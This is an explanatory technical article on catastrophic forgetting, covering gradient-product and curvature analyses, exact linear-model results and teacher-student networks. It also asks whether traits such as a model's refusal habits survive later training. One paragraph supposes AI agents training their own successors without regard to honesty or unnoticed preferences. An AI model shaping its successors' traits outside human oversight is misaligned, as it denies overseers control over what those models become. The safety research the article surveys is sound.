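# Similarity between successive training tasks as a predictor of which earlier traits survive

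## How later training overwrites earlier training

Catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference, is the abrupt loss of earlier learning that can occur when a neural network trains on something new. The loss is rarely uniform, and one skill may vanish while another survives the same training almost intact. One possible explanation is how similar the new training is to the old. The question applies to skills, facts and behavioural traits, such as a language model's tendency to refuse certain requests, which developers instil in one round of training and hope to keep through later rounds that have other purposes.

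A neural network is a mathematical function that contains many adjustable numbers, its weights. Training requires a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, recomputes the gradient at the new position, and repeats. With θ for the weights, g for the gradient and η (eta) for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step, each update is

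θ_new = θ − η g

This formula has no term for what the network learned before, because g is computed only from the current examples. Suppose the network has learned task A and is now trained only on task B. The updates lower the loss on B, but as a side effect they may also change performance on A considerably, since A's answers depend on the same weights.

Researchers who used networks as models of human memory noticed the effects of overwriting at the end of the 1980s. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) credits two papers with bringing the problem to general attention. In the first, from 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 addition facts that involve a one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got them all right, then trained it on the 17 facts that involve a two. Within one to five learning trials on the twos, accuracy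 on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by fifteen trials it was zero. People do not forget this abruptly. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, subjects learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, and their memory of the old pairs faded gradually.

In the other paper, *Connectionist models of recognition memory* (1990), Ratcliff found the same rapid loss of well-learned material. He tried several variants of the network, including one with memories already in place, but none solved the problem. French traced the trouble to the single set of shared weights, which also lets a network generalise to examples it has not seen. Separate weights for every task would prevent the damage, but the network would lose much of what makes it useful.

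### Forgetting, transfer and interference

Here, task A is the earlier task and task B is the later one. Forgetting is the rise in error on A that training on B causes. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) defines it as the error on A some time after the switch to B, minus the error on A at the switch.

Transfer is how much learning task A helps a network learn task B afterwards. Measuring it strictly requires a comparison with a second network that learns B without A. Lee and colleagues skip this comparison and measure how far the error on B has fallen since the switch from A, so "transfer" in their results is a looser quantity. Interference is how much learning one task harms performance on another, whichever came first.

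These definitions leave room for disagreement about how much a network has forgotten. A network that fails every old question may relearn the answers much faster than it first learned them, in which case it had retained something of the old task. Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021), in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, compared four optimisers (the procedures that turn gradients into weight updates) on recognising handwritten digits. RMSProp did best by a wide margin on accuracy on the old digits after training on new ones, but plain gradient descent did best on speed of relearning. They recommend reporting both measures.

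### The first-order rule

How much does one step on task B change the loss on task A? Write L_A for the loss on A, and g_A and g_B for the gradients of the two losses at the present weights. The step moves the weights by −η g_B. For a short step the loss surface is nearly flat, so the change in L_A is close to the slope times the displacement:

change in L_A ≈ g_A · (−η g_B) = −η (g_A · g_B)

The dot denotes the dot product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) notes in its version of the derivation that the approximation leaves out a remainder of order η². Halving the step therefore cuts the leading error to about a quarter.

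For example, a network with two weights might have gradients g_A = (3, 0) on task A and g_B = (−1, 2) on task B, with a learning rate of η = 0.1. The dot product of the gradients is 3 × (−1) + 0 × 2 = −3, so a training step on B changes the loss on A by −0.1 × (−3) = +0.3. The same step lowers the loss on B by 0.1 × (1 + 4) = 0.5. The increase in A's loss comes entirely from the first weight, which the two tasks push in opposite directions, because A's slope along the second weight is zero.

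Now let g_B = (0, 2). The two gradients are perpendicular, so their dot product is zero. To first order, a training step on B lowers B's loss by 0.4 and does not change A's loss. If g_B is (1, 2) instead, the dot product is 3, and the step on B also lowers A's loss by 0.3.

*Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) defines transfer between two examples as a positive dot product of their gradients, and interference as a negative one. The product is the same whichever task comes first, so at any given setting of the weights, if a step on task B hurts task A, an equal step on A hurts B. *Does RoBERTa Perform Better than BERT in Continual Learning* (2024) assumes the expected product is zero when two tasks have no knowledge to transfer to each other. Geometry seems to support this assumption, since two random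 directions in a million-dimensional space are almost exactly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.001.

The gradient product has some power to predict what a language model forgets. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained each model on the test questions it had got wrong. They then measured forgetting among the questions it had already answered correctly and whose gradient product with the new material was negative. On a broad general-knowledge exam, a model with 7 billion weights forgot 36.0% of the most negative third and 0.9% of the least negative third. The difference was much smaller for one model on medical questions, at 12.6% and 11.1%.

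### Where the rule stops working

The rule describes one short step, and it is uninformative at a minimum of L_A, where it would be most useful. Training on A pushes L_A towards such a minimum, where g_A is zero, so the rule predicts no change whatever B does. The change in L_A then depends on curvature, the rate at which the slope changes as the weights move. Suppose L_A has curvature 10 along the second weight in the example above. The perpendicular step, which the rule treats as harmless, moves that weight by 0.2, so L_A rises by ½ × 10 × 0.2² = 0.2. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh et al., 2020) bases its analysis on this effect, with forgetting depending on the curvature of A's loss and on how far, and in which direction, B moves the weights.

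Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, used small image classifiers to measure how much of the damage early in training on B comes from slope and how much from curvature. When the network had learned A well, the slope term made up 25–35% of the total if each task had its own outputs, and 10–12% if the tasks shared outputs. When the network had only half learned A and each task had its own outputs, the slope term made up 57%. So the first-order rule matters most for things a network has learned incompletely.

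Training on a new task can interfere with an old one even when the two are unrelated. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 10% of the update for a new task lay along the 0.06% of directions in which the old task's loss was most sharply curved. The alignment persisted when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of text. Random changes to the weights caused negligible forgetting by comparison, because a trained network's loss is sharply curved along very few directions. Peng and colleagues attribute the alignment to the old training, which leaves the weights of a deep network in a state that funnels later gradients into the same few directions.

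How far training moves the weights also matters. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, built a first-order model of how language models respond to small changes in their weights. In their main tests, its predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.974 or higher, but five preregistered predictions of actual forgetting failed. In the smallest language model, forgetting a single fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than the largest one they had checked.

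Most language models train with optimisers such as Adam, which blend the current gradient with a fading average of earlier ones, so the actual displacement can differ from −η g_B. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026) replayed 13 training runs update by update in *A Step Towards Forgetting*. In every run, the earlier gradients on balance pushed down the probability of the old task's answers, while the current gradient pushed it up.

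### What "similar tasks" can mean

Two tasks can resemble each other in their inputs, in the internal features a network uses to solve them, or in the answers they require. If a network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs next learns to detect whether each photograph was taken indoors, the inputs are the same, but the useful features and the answers differ. If it instead learns to sort drawings of cats and dogs, the inputs change, but many features and all the answers carry over. If someone swaps the labels, so that every cat is now labeled "dog", the inputs and features stay the same, but every answer the network learned earlier is now wrong.

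The gradient product shows why these cases behave differently. Take one example from each task and let the loss be half the squared error, ½(f − y)², where f is the network's output and y the correct answer. The gradient is then the error (f − y) times the gradient of the output, written ∇f, and the product becomes

g_A · g_B = (f_A − y_A)(f_B − y_B) × (∇f_A · ∇f_B)

The last factor measures how far the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same way, which is affected by the inputs and features. If it is zero, the first-order effect is zero whatever the answers are. When it is positive, a larger value means that learning one output helps the other more if their errors require both to move in the same direction, and hurts it more if they require opposite movements.

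Much apparent disagreement about similarity comes from mixing these senses. Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, conclude that forgetting increases as tasks align, by which they mean that the tasks' features overlap. Their formula also includes what the network still has to learn of B, and if nothing is left to learn, there is no forgetting however great the overlap. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) reports the opposite trend, with forgetting growing as B moves from identical to A towards the reverse of A. Both results can be true because the 2026 paper changes the required answers. Lee and colleagues, who vary features and answers separately, find the most forgetting at intermediate similarity when tasks depend on similar features.

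Researchers use several measures of similarity, and they do not all capture the same thing:

- Gradient cosine is the dot product of the two loss gradients divided by their lengths. It runs from −1 (opposed) through 0 (right angles) to 1 (same direction), and in the worked example it is about −0.45. It mixes features and answers, and it holds only at the weights where someone computes it.
- Feature-kernel overlap compares the output gradients ∇f that the two tasks' examples produce, using the angles between the spaces they span. The correct answers play no part in it. The "NTK" in the title by Doan and colleagues stands for neural tangent kernel, the table of dot products between these gradients.
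- Centred kernel alignment compares two sets of internal activations for the same inputs, for instance from one network before and after training on B. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it as a cosine between two centred tables of pairwise similarities, with scores from 0 to 1. Ramasesh and colleagues used it in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) to study how a network's internal representations change. It too ignores the answers.

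### Traits, skills and facts

A trait is a stable tendency in a model's behaviour, such as a preference, a refusal habit or a style of writing. A skill is something the model can do, and a fact is something it can correctly report. A model that has lost its habit of refusing dangerous requests may still be able to recognise them.

Some evaluations measure general capability and alignment separately. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) measures general capability as average performance on a set of benchmarks, and alignment as how often the model gives higher probability to the response people preferred than to the one they rejected.

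A behaviour can also disappear from a model's output while the ability behind it remains. Ruscio and colleagues trained language models to label the sentiment of sentences and then to label news topics. The total probability of the old answer words fell in all 18 runs, but in 16 of them the models became better on average at telling the right old answer from the wrong one. In three runs of one model, final accuracy on the sentiment task was 0% when the model could answer with any word, but 63% to 81% when it could choose only among the old answers. These experiments tested a skill, so they are only indirect evidence about traits.

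The first-order rule also applies to traits if L_A measures how far the model's behaviour departs from the trait. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) suggests that traits and skills may not be equally fragile. It reports that capability training tended to degrade earlier safety training more than safety training degraded earlier capability training, and that the loss surface was generally more sharply curved after safety training.

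A successor model may be trained for goals unrelated to a trait its predecessor had. If "unrelated" means that the gradients are at right angles, the first-order rule predicts that the trait will survive, at least for small steps. The curvature results give a reason to doubt this, since training on an unrelated task can still move the weights in the directions to which the old behaviour is most sensitive. Whether the trait survives may also depend on which kind of similarity is missing, because training can be unrelated to a trait in its purpose and still use the same inputs and features.

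The question matters in practice for AI agents that might train their own successors. An agent that trains a successor to write better code may not consider honesty, or some odd preference that nobody has noticed. If such traits persist by default, the successor inherits both good and bad ones without anyone intending it. If later training erases them, each generation will have only the traits that someone deliberately trained into it again.

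## Linear models: an exact relation between overlap and forgetting

In a linear model, we can calculate exactly how much training on task B damages task A. The model multiplies each number in its input by a weight and adds up the results, so its output is f(x) = w · x, where w is the list of weights. Because it learns no internal features, two tasks can differ only in their inputs and in the answers they require. We can therefore vary the similarity of the inputs while holding the similarity of the answers fixed, or vice versa.

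### One example per task

Suppose task A consists of a single input x_A with the correct answer y_A, and task B of a single input x_B with the answer y_B. Both inputs are vectors of length 1, at an angle θ to each other, and some weight vector w* gives the right answer on both. The gradient of the error on an example always lies along that example's input, so gradient descent moves the weights along x_A during task A and along x_B during task B. Starting from zero weights, training goes as follows:

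1. Training on A ends at the weights y_A x_A. The model has learned the part of w* that lies along x_A and nothing else. In the plane that contains x_A and x_B, let u be the direction at right angles to x_A, and let c be the length of w* along u. So c measures the part of w* in that plane that task A left unlearned.
2. When training on B begins, the model's error on B comes entirely from this missing part. Because x_B = cosθ x_A + sinθ u, the error has size c sinθ.
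3. Training on B removes the error by moving the weights a distance of c sinθ along x_B. The output on A changes by this distance times x_A · x_B, which equals cosθ.

The error on A was zero before the switch. Measured as squared error, then,

forgetting = c² cos²θ sin²θ

For example, let x_A = (1, 0), w* = (1, 1) and θ = 45°. Training on A gives the weights (1, 0), which produce 0.71 on B when the correct answer is 1.41. Training on B corrects this error by adding (0.5, 0.5) to the weights. The output on A is now 1.5 instead of 1, a squared error of 0.25.

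If x_B turns within a fixed plane while w* stays the same, c does not change, and forgetting depends only on the angle. All squared errors in this table are multiples of c²:

| Angle θ | Squared error on B at the switch (sin²θ) | Share that reaches A (cos²θ) | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10° | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.029 |
| 30° | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 45° | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 60° | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
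| 90° | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At 0° the two inputs are the same, and so are the answers, because w* solves both tasks. The model has nothing left to learn, so its weights do not move. At 90° it has a lot to learn about B, but moving the weights along x_B does not affect the output for A. Forgetting requires both something new to learn and enough overlap between the inputs that learning it changes the output for A. The product of these two factors is largest at 45°.

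### Conflicting answers

The same calculation works for any answers. If r is the model's error on B at the switch, forgetting is r² cos²θ. If the inputs are identical but the answer is reversed, so that y_B = −y_A, the output has to move from y_A to −y_A, which leaves a squared error of 4y_A² on task A. Forgetting is now greatest for identical inputs, instead of peaking at intermediate similarity, and it falls steadily as the inputs move apart, to 1.46y_A² at 45°, 0.56y_A² at 60° and zero at 90°.

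This is consistent with the earlier formula. At any angle above zero, some w* solves both tasks even when their answers are opposite, but c grows without limit as the two inputs approach each other. A peak at 45° therefore depends on similar inputs having similar answers.

Simulated electrical circuits that learn by adjusting their conductances behave in much the same way. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* kept two input patterns fixed and gave task B random answers. The more B's answers preserved the order of A's two outputs, the less the circuit forgot (correlation −0.935). Gradient overlap at the start of training on B predicted forgetting less well (−0.691), so when tasks share inputs, comparing their answers can evidently be more informative than comparing their gradients.

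### Many examples per task

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, extend the analysis to tasks with many examples. They assume that the model is overparameterised, so that infinitely many weight vectors fit each task, and that some weight vector w* of length at most 1 fits every task. Gradient descent then ends at the solution nearest to its starting point, so training on each task removes the part of the error, w − w*, that lies in the span of that task's inputs.

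Two such tasks have several angles between them, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction that A's inputs span and any direction that B's inputs span. The next is the smallest angle among directions at right angles to those already chosen, and so on. Evron and colleagues prove that training on B causes no forgetting of A, for any answers that a single solution can fit, exactly when every principal angle is 0° or 90°. Task B can therefore reuse some of A's directions in full and add others at right angles to them without causing forgetting, which comes from directions that overlap only partially.

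Evron and colleagues measure forgetting as the average error over both tasks. The error on B is zero after training on it, so their worst case after a single pass is half the value given by the one-example formula and peaks at 0.125 at 45°. Doan and colleagues had linked closer alignment to more forgetting, and Evron and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a looser upper bound in that earlier work.

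The peak moves if training alternates between the tasks. After k rounds of training the worst case is

½ (cos²θ)^(k−1) sin²θ

which is largest where sin²θ = 1/k. After five passes over both tasks (k = 10), the worst angle is about 18°, and forgetting there is only 0.019. Nearly parallel tasks interfere little at first, but each round also removes little of the remaining error, so they are the slowest to settle.

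In a long sequence, the similarity of neighbouring tasks can be misleading. Evron and colleagues construct sequences of tasks, each similar to the one before, in which average forgetting comes arbitrarily close to its maximum even though a single w* solves every task. In two dimensions, for example, the model forgets nothing if an input at 90° directly follows task A. If ten tasks turn the input through the same 90° in steps of 9°, the squared error on A ends at 0.78c². Each step rotates the remaining error by 9° and shortens it by only about 1%, and by the end the error lies along x_A.

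### Random rotations and spare dimensions

Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Over-Parameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, study a kind of dissimilarity closer to that in common benchmarks. Task B keeps A's answers but randomly rotates A's inputs within m of the p dimensions. The ratio α = m/p measures how unlike the tasks are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (the rotation involves every dimension). They average forgetting over random rotations, take the worst possible data for task A, and divide out the scale of the data and of the weights.

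If A's data occupy a tiny share of the dimensions, the model is highly overparameterised and worst-case forgetting is α²(1 − α)², which peaks at 0.0625 when α = 0.5. The one-example case explains the formula. With very many dimensions, rotating a share α of them leaves a cosine of about 1 − α between the old and new inputs. After task A, the model's output on the rotated input is (1 − α)y_A. The correct answer is still y_A, so the error is αy_A. Multiplying the squared error by cos²θ = (1 − α)² gives the formula. The peak is at a cosine of 0.5, or 60°, because here B's answer stays fixed as the input rotates.

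The opposite extreme is the interpolation threshold, where A's data span every dimension and only one weight vector fits them. Task B then also has a unique solution, and training on B moves the weights all the way to it. A's solution survives only where it matches B's. Worst-case forgetting is 2α, which rises steadily as the tasks become less alike, so the peak disappears.

The peak appears only when the data use a small share of the dimensions. When A's data use 1% of them, the general formula of Goldfarb and colleagues gives forgetting of about 0.061 at α = 0.5 and 0.010 at α = 1. When the data use 10%, forgetting keeps rising with α and reaches 0.119 at α = 1, even though the two tasks still almost certainly share a solution. At 10%, the inputs of two unrelated tasks occupy enough of the space to overlap partially by chance.

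This is consistent with the 45° result, because α measures how much of the space the rotation involves, not the angle it produces. Goldfarb and colleagues point out that two random directions in a plane are typically about 45° apart, which is the worst case in Evron and colleagues' analysis. In a space of very many dimensions, they are nearly at right angles, which causes little forgetting. At α = 1, forgetting can therefore be maximal or minimal, depending on the size of the model.

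### Upper bounds and the peak

In *Formalizing Forgetting*, Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026) prove upper bounds on forgetting for any model with a convex (bowl-shaped) loss that is trained on each example only once. They measure dissimilarity as the squared distance between the best weights for the two tasks, and define forgetting as the increase in the model's squared distance from A's best weights. For two tasks with plenty of data and a loss that curves upwards in every direction, the bound is (2 + q) times the dissimilarity, plus a noise term, where q lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the amount of data per task grows. In all of their bounds, the dissimilarity has a weight of zero or more, so the bounds never fall as tasks become less alike.

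An upper bound on forgetting can keep rising while forgetting falls. In the one-example case, forgetting is c² cos²θ sin²θ, which never exceeds c² sin²θ. This bound increases up to 90°, but forgetting falls after 45°. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that an upper bound does not capture such effects, and they note that a 2023 exact analysis of linear models can give dissimilarity a negative weight.

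How forgetting is measured also matters. In the one-example case, training on B moves the weights a distance of c sinθ from where task A left them. Forgetting measured by this distance is greatest at 90°, even though the model's answer on A is unchanged there. Distance in weights can therefore overstate the loss of behaviour when a model has many more weights than it needs.

### Curvature and the limits of first-order prediction

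The first-order rule predicts none of these results, because A's average gradient is zero once the model has learned A. The change in A's loss comes from the curvature term instead:

change in L_A ≈ ½ Δwᵀ H Δw

Here Δw is the total change in the weights during training on B, and H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of A's loss. The product ΔwᵀHΔw is the curvature of the loss along Δw times the squared length of Δw. For a single example with the loss ½(error)², the curvature is 1 along x_A and 0 in every perpendicular direction. The formula then gives ½r² cos²θ, the exact result for that loss. For a linear model with squared error, the expansion of the loss has no higher-order terms, so the formula holds however far the weights move.

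For other models, the relation holds only near the parameters reached by training on A. According to *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026), the old task's loss in that neighbourhood depends on the parameters' displacement and the curvature along it, regardless of the training method. *Local vs Global continual learning* (2024) shows that avoiding forgetting in this neighbourhood requires each update to follow directions in which the combined loss of the earlier tasks is flat. An overparameterised linear model has many such directions, because the loss does not change along any direction at right angles to the earlier inputs.

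*Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* tested both factors in the formula, the sharpness of A's minimum and the distance that B moves the weights, on images of handwritten digits with shuffled pixels. It compared ordinary training with a "stable" regime designed to find flatter minima, using small batches, a decaying learning rate and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). Its measure of forgetting was 19.4 with ordinary training on both tasks and 1.6 with stable training on both. Stable training on A alone reduced forgetting more than stable training on B alone, to 4.8 compared with 12.5.

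In a deep network the curvature and the gradients change as the weights move, so measurements at the start of training on B may not describe the whole run. Su and Zhang, whose forecasts of forgetting failed despite an accurate local model, investigated when local measurements give a reliable guarantee. For each fact a language model should keep, they tracked a margin, the amount by which the model favours the correct answer over the best alternative. They also measured how the margin responded to small pushes on the weights at different points of a reference run. When these responses changed during the run by less than the margin's distance from the point of forgetting, the models forgot nothing in 44,976 combinations of a fact and a training run.

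However, only 31% of the facts met this condition, and most of the others also survived. The test is much better at identifying facts that are safe than facts that the model will lose. The guarantee also covers only 40 to 80 steps of plain gradient descent on LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights that are trained while the original weights stay frozen. Under the Adam optimiser, the responses stopped being proportional to the size of the push after about ten steps.

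### Would unrelated traits persist by default?

When θ is close to 90°, forgetting in the one-example case is roughly c² cos²θ. Random directions in a large network are nearly perpendicular. The squares of the n components of a unit vector add up to 1, so in a random direction each square averages 1/n, and the cosine between two random directions is of order 1/√n. For a billion weights, the cosine is about 0.00003 and its square is about one billionth. This suggests that traits unrelated to later training should persist by default.

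Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, give the argument a formal version for language models before criticising it. They show that an update of length η in a random direction harms a trait on average by

η² Tr(F) / 2n

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which plays the role of the Hessian here, and Tr(F) is the sum of its curvatures. Suppose that a trait depends on 1,000 equally sharp directions out of a billion. A random update then does a millionth of the damage of an equally long update within those 1,000 directions.

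Random changes seem to be almost harmless in practice. When Su and Zhang pushed a model's weights in random directions, the effect on its factual knowledge was too small to distinguish from numerical noise. But the argument works only if the changes made by real training resemble random ones, and there are several reasons to doubt that they do.

Real tasks appear to share directions. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 1,200 models, including 500 LoRA adapters for one language model and 500 image models. Models with the same architecture differed mainly along a few shared directions in each layer, even when they had learned different tasks. If two tasks effectively draw from 100 directions, the typical cosine between them is 0.1, which is thousands of times larger than the estimate for a billion weights. The true number of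 directions is hard to determine because the paper mostly analyses the rows and columns of weight matrices separately, and these could combine in many ways. Even when tasks share directions, the overlap can help the old task as well as harm it. Peng and colleagues' finding that new updates concentrate where the old loss is sharpest is more direct evidence against the assumption that task directions are random.

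Small effects can also add up if every step moves the weights slightly in the same harmful direction. The displacement then grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the damage grows with the square of that number. Springer and colleagues describe a mechanism that makes damage grow faster, in which training starts at right angles to the directions that affect the trait and then curves towards them. Suppose that B's loss is −w₁ + k w₁w₂, that the trait depends only on w₂, and that both weights start at zero. B's gradient initially has no component along w₂. As w₁ grows, so does the slope along w₂, and after a training time t, w₂ has moved by about −kt²/2. If the trait's loss has curvature λ along w₂, the damage is about λk²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

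Springer and colleagues prove that damage grows at least this fast early in training if the trait is concentrated in a few sharp directions and the curvature of B's loss steers the weights towards them. They call the damage inevitable under these conditions, but the theorem does not show how often real tasks meet them. In experiments on two language models, they scored how much each dataset's weight changes overlapped with the directions to which safe answers were sensitive. With ordinary fine-tuning, the score separated the datasets that weakened safety most from the benign ones, with one exception, but the separation was not clear with LoRA. The score uses the weight change at the end of training, so these experiments test the curvature formula but not the growth law.

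This bending does not occur in a linear model if the inputs that bring out the trait are at right angles to every one of B's inputs. Training on B moves the weights only along B's inputs, so in this case it never affects the trait. A gradient product of zero at the start is a weaker condition, because the contributions of B's examples may cancel at first and stop cancelling later.

A behaviour is preserved only if the later weight change leaves the outputs unchanged on all the inputs where the behaviour matters. Making that change perpendicular to the earlier one does not guarantee this. Suppose task A requires an output of 1 on the input (1, 0) and an output of 0 on (0, 1). Training from zero moves the weights by (1, 0). A later change of (0, 1) is perpendicular to that one, yet it raises the output on the second input from 0 to 1. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) proves a general version of this point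 for combining a reasoning model with an instruction-following one. The main directions of the two sets of weight changes were largely perpendicular, with cosines mostly below 0.1, but this did not guarantee that the combined model would keep the reasoning model's output format.

Weight decay, a common setting, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, whatever the task. The gradient for B counteracts this shrinkage in the weights that B depends on, but nothing restores the rest. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, each step removes 0.001% of every weight. A linear model's output on a task at right angles to B would fall by about 10% after 10,000 steps and by 63% after 100,000.

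Noise has a slower effect. In a linear model, the randomness from sampling B's examples moves the weights only along the directions of B's inputs, but rounding errors and noise added directly to the weights can move them in any direction. If these disturbances are independent from one step to the next, the expected damage follows the formula for random updates and grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

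## Networks that learn features: shared features and shared answers

In a linear model, the inputs are the features. A network with hidden layers learns its own features, so training on task B can damage task A by changing either the features that A uses or the readout, the mapping from features to answers. Artificial tasks let researchers vary the features and the readout separately, which is hard with photographs or text because nobody knows exactly which features a task requires.

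### The teacher-student method

The teacher-student method uses one network to define a task for another. The "teacher" has fixed, random weights. Experimenters feed it random inputs and train a "student" network to reproduce its outputs. To study forgetting, they train the student on two teachers in turn, after choosing how similar the teachers' weights are.

In their 2021 paper, Lee and colleagues used two-layer networks. Each hidden unit multiplies the D inputs by its feature weights w_k, adds up the results and passes the sum through an S-shaped function g. The readout weights h_k then combine the units into an output:

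f(x) = Σ h_k g(w_k · x / √D)

In the simplest version, each teacher has one hidden unit and the student has two. That is enough for both tasks, so a lack of capacity cannot explain any forgetting. The student has a separate set of readout weights, or "head", for each task. Training on B starts a new head and leaves A's unchanged, but both heads read from the same hidden units, so forgetting can come only from changes in the features.

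The overlap V measures similarity as the cosine of the angle between the two teachers' feature weights. It is 0 when the features are unrelated and 1 when they are identical.

This setup is simple enough to predict the error without running the training. An input affects the outputs only through its products with the weight vectors of four hidden units, two in the student and one in each teacher. Because the inputs are normally distributed, so are these products, and their variances and covariances are just the overlaps between the weight vectors. The average error on each task then depends only on the overlaps and the readout weights. Each training example changes the overlaps a little, and when D is very large the random part of the changes averages out, which leaves a set of differential equations. For the overlap R_k between student unit k and the current teacher, the equation is

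dR_k/dτ = −α h_k ⟨g′(λ_k) Δ ρ⟩

Here τ is the number of training examples divided by D, α is the learning rate, and Δ is the student's error. The input's products with the weights of the student unit and the teacher unit are λ_k and ρ, g′ is the slope of g, and angle brackets denote an average over inputs. Because of the factor h_k, training changes a unit's features only to the extent that the current task's head uses that unit. With 10,000 inputs, the predicted errors closely matched those of a simulated network.

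When the student had learned A well before the switch, forgetting was greatest at intermediate V, as Ramasesh and colleagues had seen in image classifiers. At V = 0, the error on A stayed flat for a while and then rose slightly. At V = 1, it rose quickly at first, then fell and settled at a fairly low level. Identical tasks leave a linear model nothing new to learn, but here the student still has to learn a new head. Until the head's weights are large enough, gradient descent partly compensates by changing the features.

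Transfer also changed over time. The error on B initially fell faster when the teachers were more alike, but all the students then reached a plateau, and only those with nearly unrelated teachers escaped it. The same student could learn B from random starting weights, so learning a similar task first hindered it in the long run.

### Re-using a unit or recruiting another

Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022), in *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, traced the peak to individual hidden units. The title refers to the psychologist Abraham Maslow's remark that people whose only tool is a hammer are tempted to treat everything as a nail. The explanation runs as follows:

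1. During task A, one student unit aligns with teacher A's unit. The other stays almost inactive.
2. When task B begins, the new head starts to use the specialised unit if its output helps to predict B's answers. The equations give the initial growth of its readout weight as proportional to arcsin(V/2), which is zero for unrelated teachers and largest for identical ones.
3. Once B's head uses the unit, training on B also turns its feature weights towards teacher B. A's head still reads from the same unit, so the error on A rises.
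4. The size of the rise depends on how far the feature weights turn.

Training on task B damages a unit learned on task A only if the network both uses that unit for B and changes it. If the tasks are very similar, the network uses the unit heavily but has little to change. If they are very different, it barely uses the unit and learns B with the idle unit instead. If the similarity is intermediate, the network uses the old unit enough to change it, and B's features are different enough from A's for the change to do harm.

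The equations also give the cost of the extreme case in which B takes over the specialised unit completely. If the feature weights have unit length and the readout weights are 1, the error on A, measured as half the average squared difference, becomes

1/3 − (2/π) arcsin(V/2)

This error is 0.33 at V = 0, 0.17 at V = 0.5 and zero at V = 1. The error at V = 0 is twice that of a network that always outputs zero. Re-using the unit would therefore do the most harm when the tasks are unrelated, which is also when the student re-uses it least.

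As this account predicts, just after the switch the weights of the student's specialised unit changed faster when the teachers were more alike, and those of the idle unit changed more slowly. Lee and colleagues also trained a small network to tell two kinds of clothing apart in photographs, then blended in images and labels from a second pair. They measured each unit's importance by how much the error rose when they switched it off. Performance on the first task depended mostly on one or two units, which tended to stay important for the second task when the tasks were more alike. This is weaker evidence, because blending changes the inputs and the answers together, and even unblended images share simple features such as edges.

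Mixing examples of A into the training on B did not remove the peak. At intermediate overlap, the student did better on both tasks when it started the mixed training from random weights than when it started from its solution to A. A strong penalty on changing the weights that mattered most for A worked better in this range, since it pushed the student to use the idle unit.

All this requires the student to specialise during task A and have a spare unit. In *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that specialisation depends heavily on the starting weights, above all on how unequal the readout weights are. When the student spreads task A over both units, training on task B rewrites both, and forgetting falls steadily as the tasks become more alike. The peak in forgetting also disappears in a specialised student if task B's head starts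 with large, unequal weights, because the student then re-uses the old unit for B. Jarvis and colleagues also obtained both shapes of curve with handwritten digits, using a second task that kept from none to all five of the first task's digits.

A trait unrelated to later training should be relatively safe if it depends on units of its own. But if the network has spread the trait over units that every task uses, unrelated training should damage it more than any other kind.

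### Similar features, different answers

Two tasks can also differ in their readouts. Lee and colleagues give the example of sorting digits into odd and even, then into those up to 4 and those above 4. Both tasks can use the same features but need different readouts. Counting blue squares and then red circles requires different features but can use the same readout.

To vary feature similarity and readout similarity separately, they simulated much wider networks, again with a separate head for each task. Peak forgetting during training was lowest when the tasks had unrelated features and identical readouts, but forgetting at the end of training was lowest when the tasks were identical. For a fixed sum of the two similarities, forgetting was greatest when the two were about equal. When only one similarity was fixed, forgetting was usually greatest at intermediate values of the other.

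Although the student started a new head for B, the readout mattered even for tasks with identical features, because it affects which features the student learns. If teacher A's readout ignores a feature, nothing in task A trains the student to learn it, and the student has to learn it later if B needs it.

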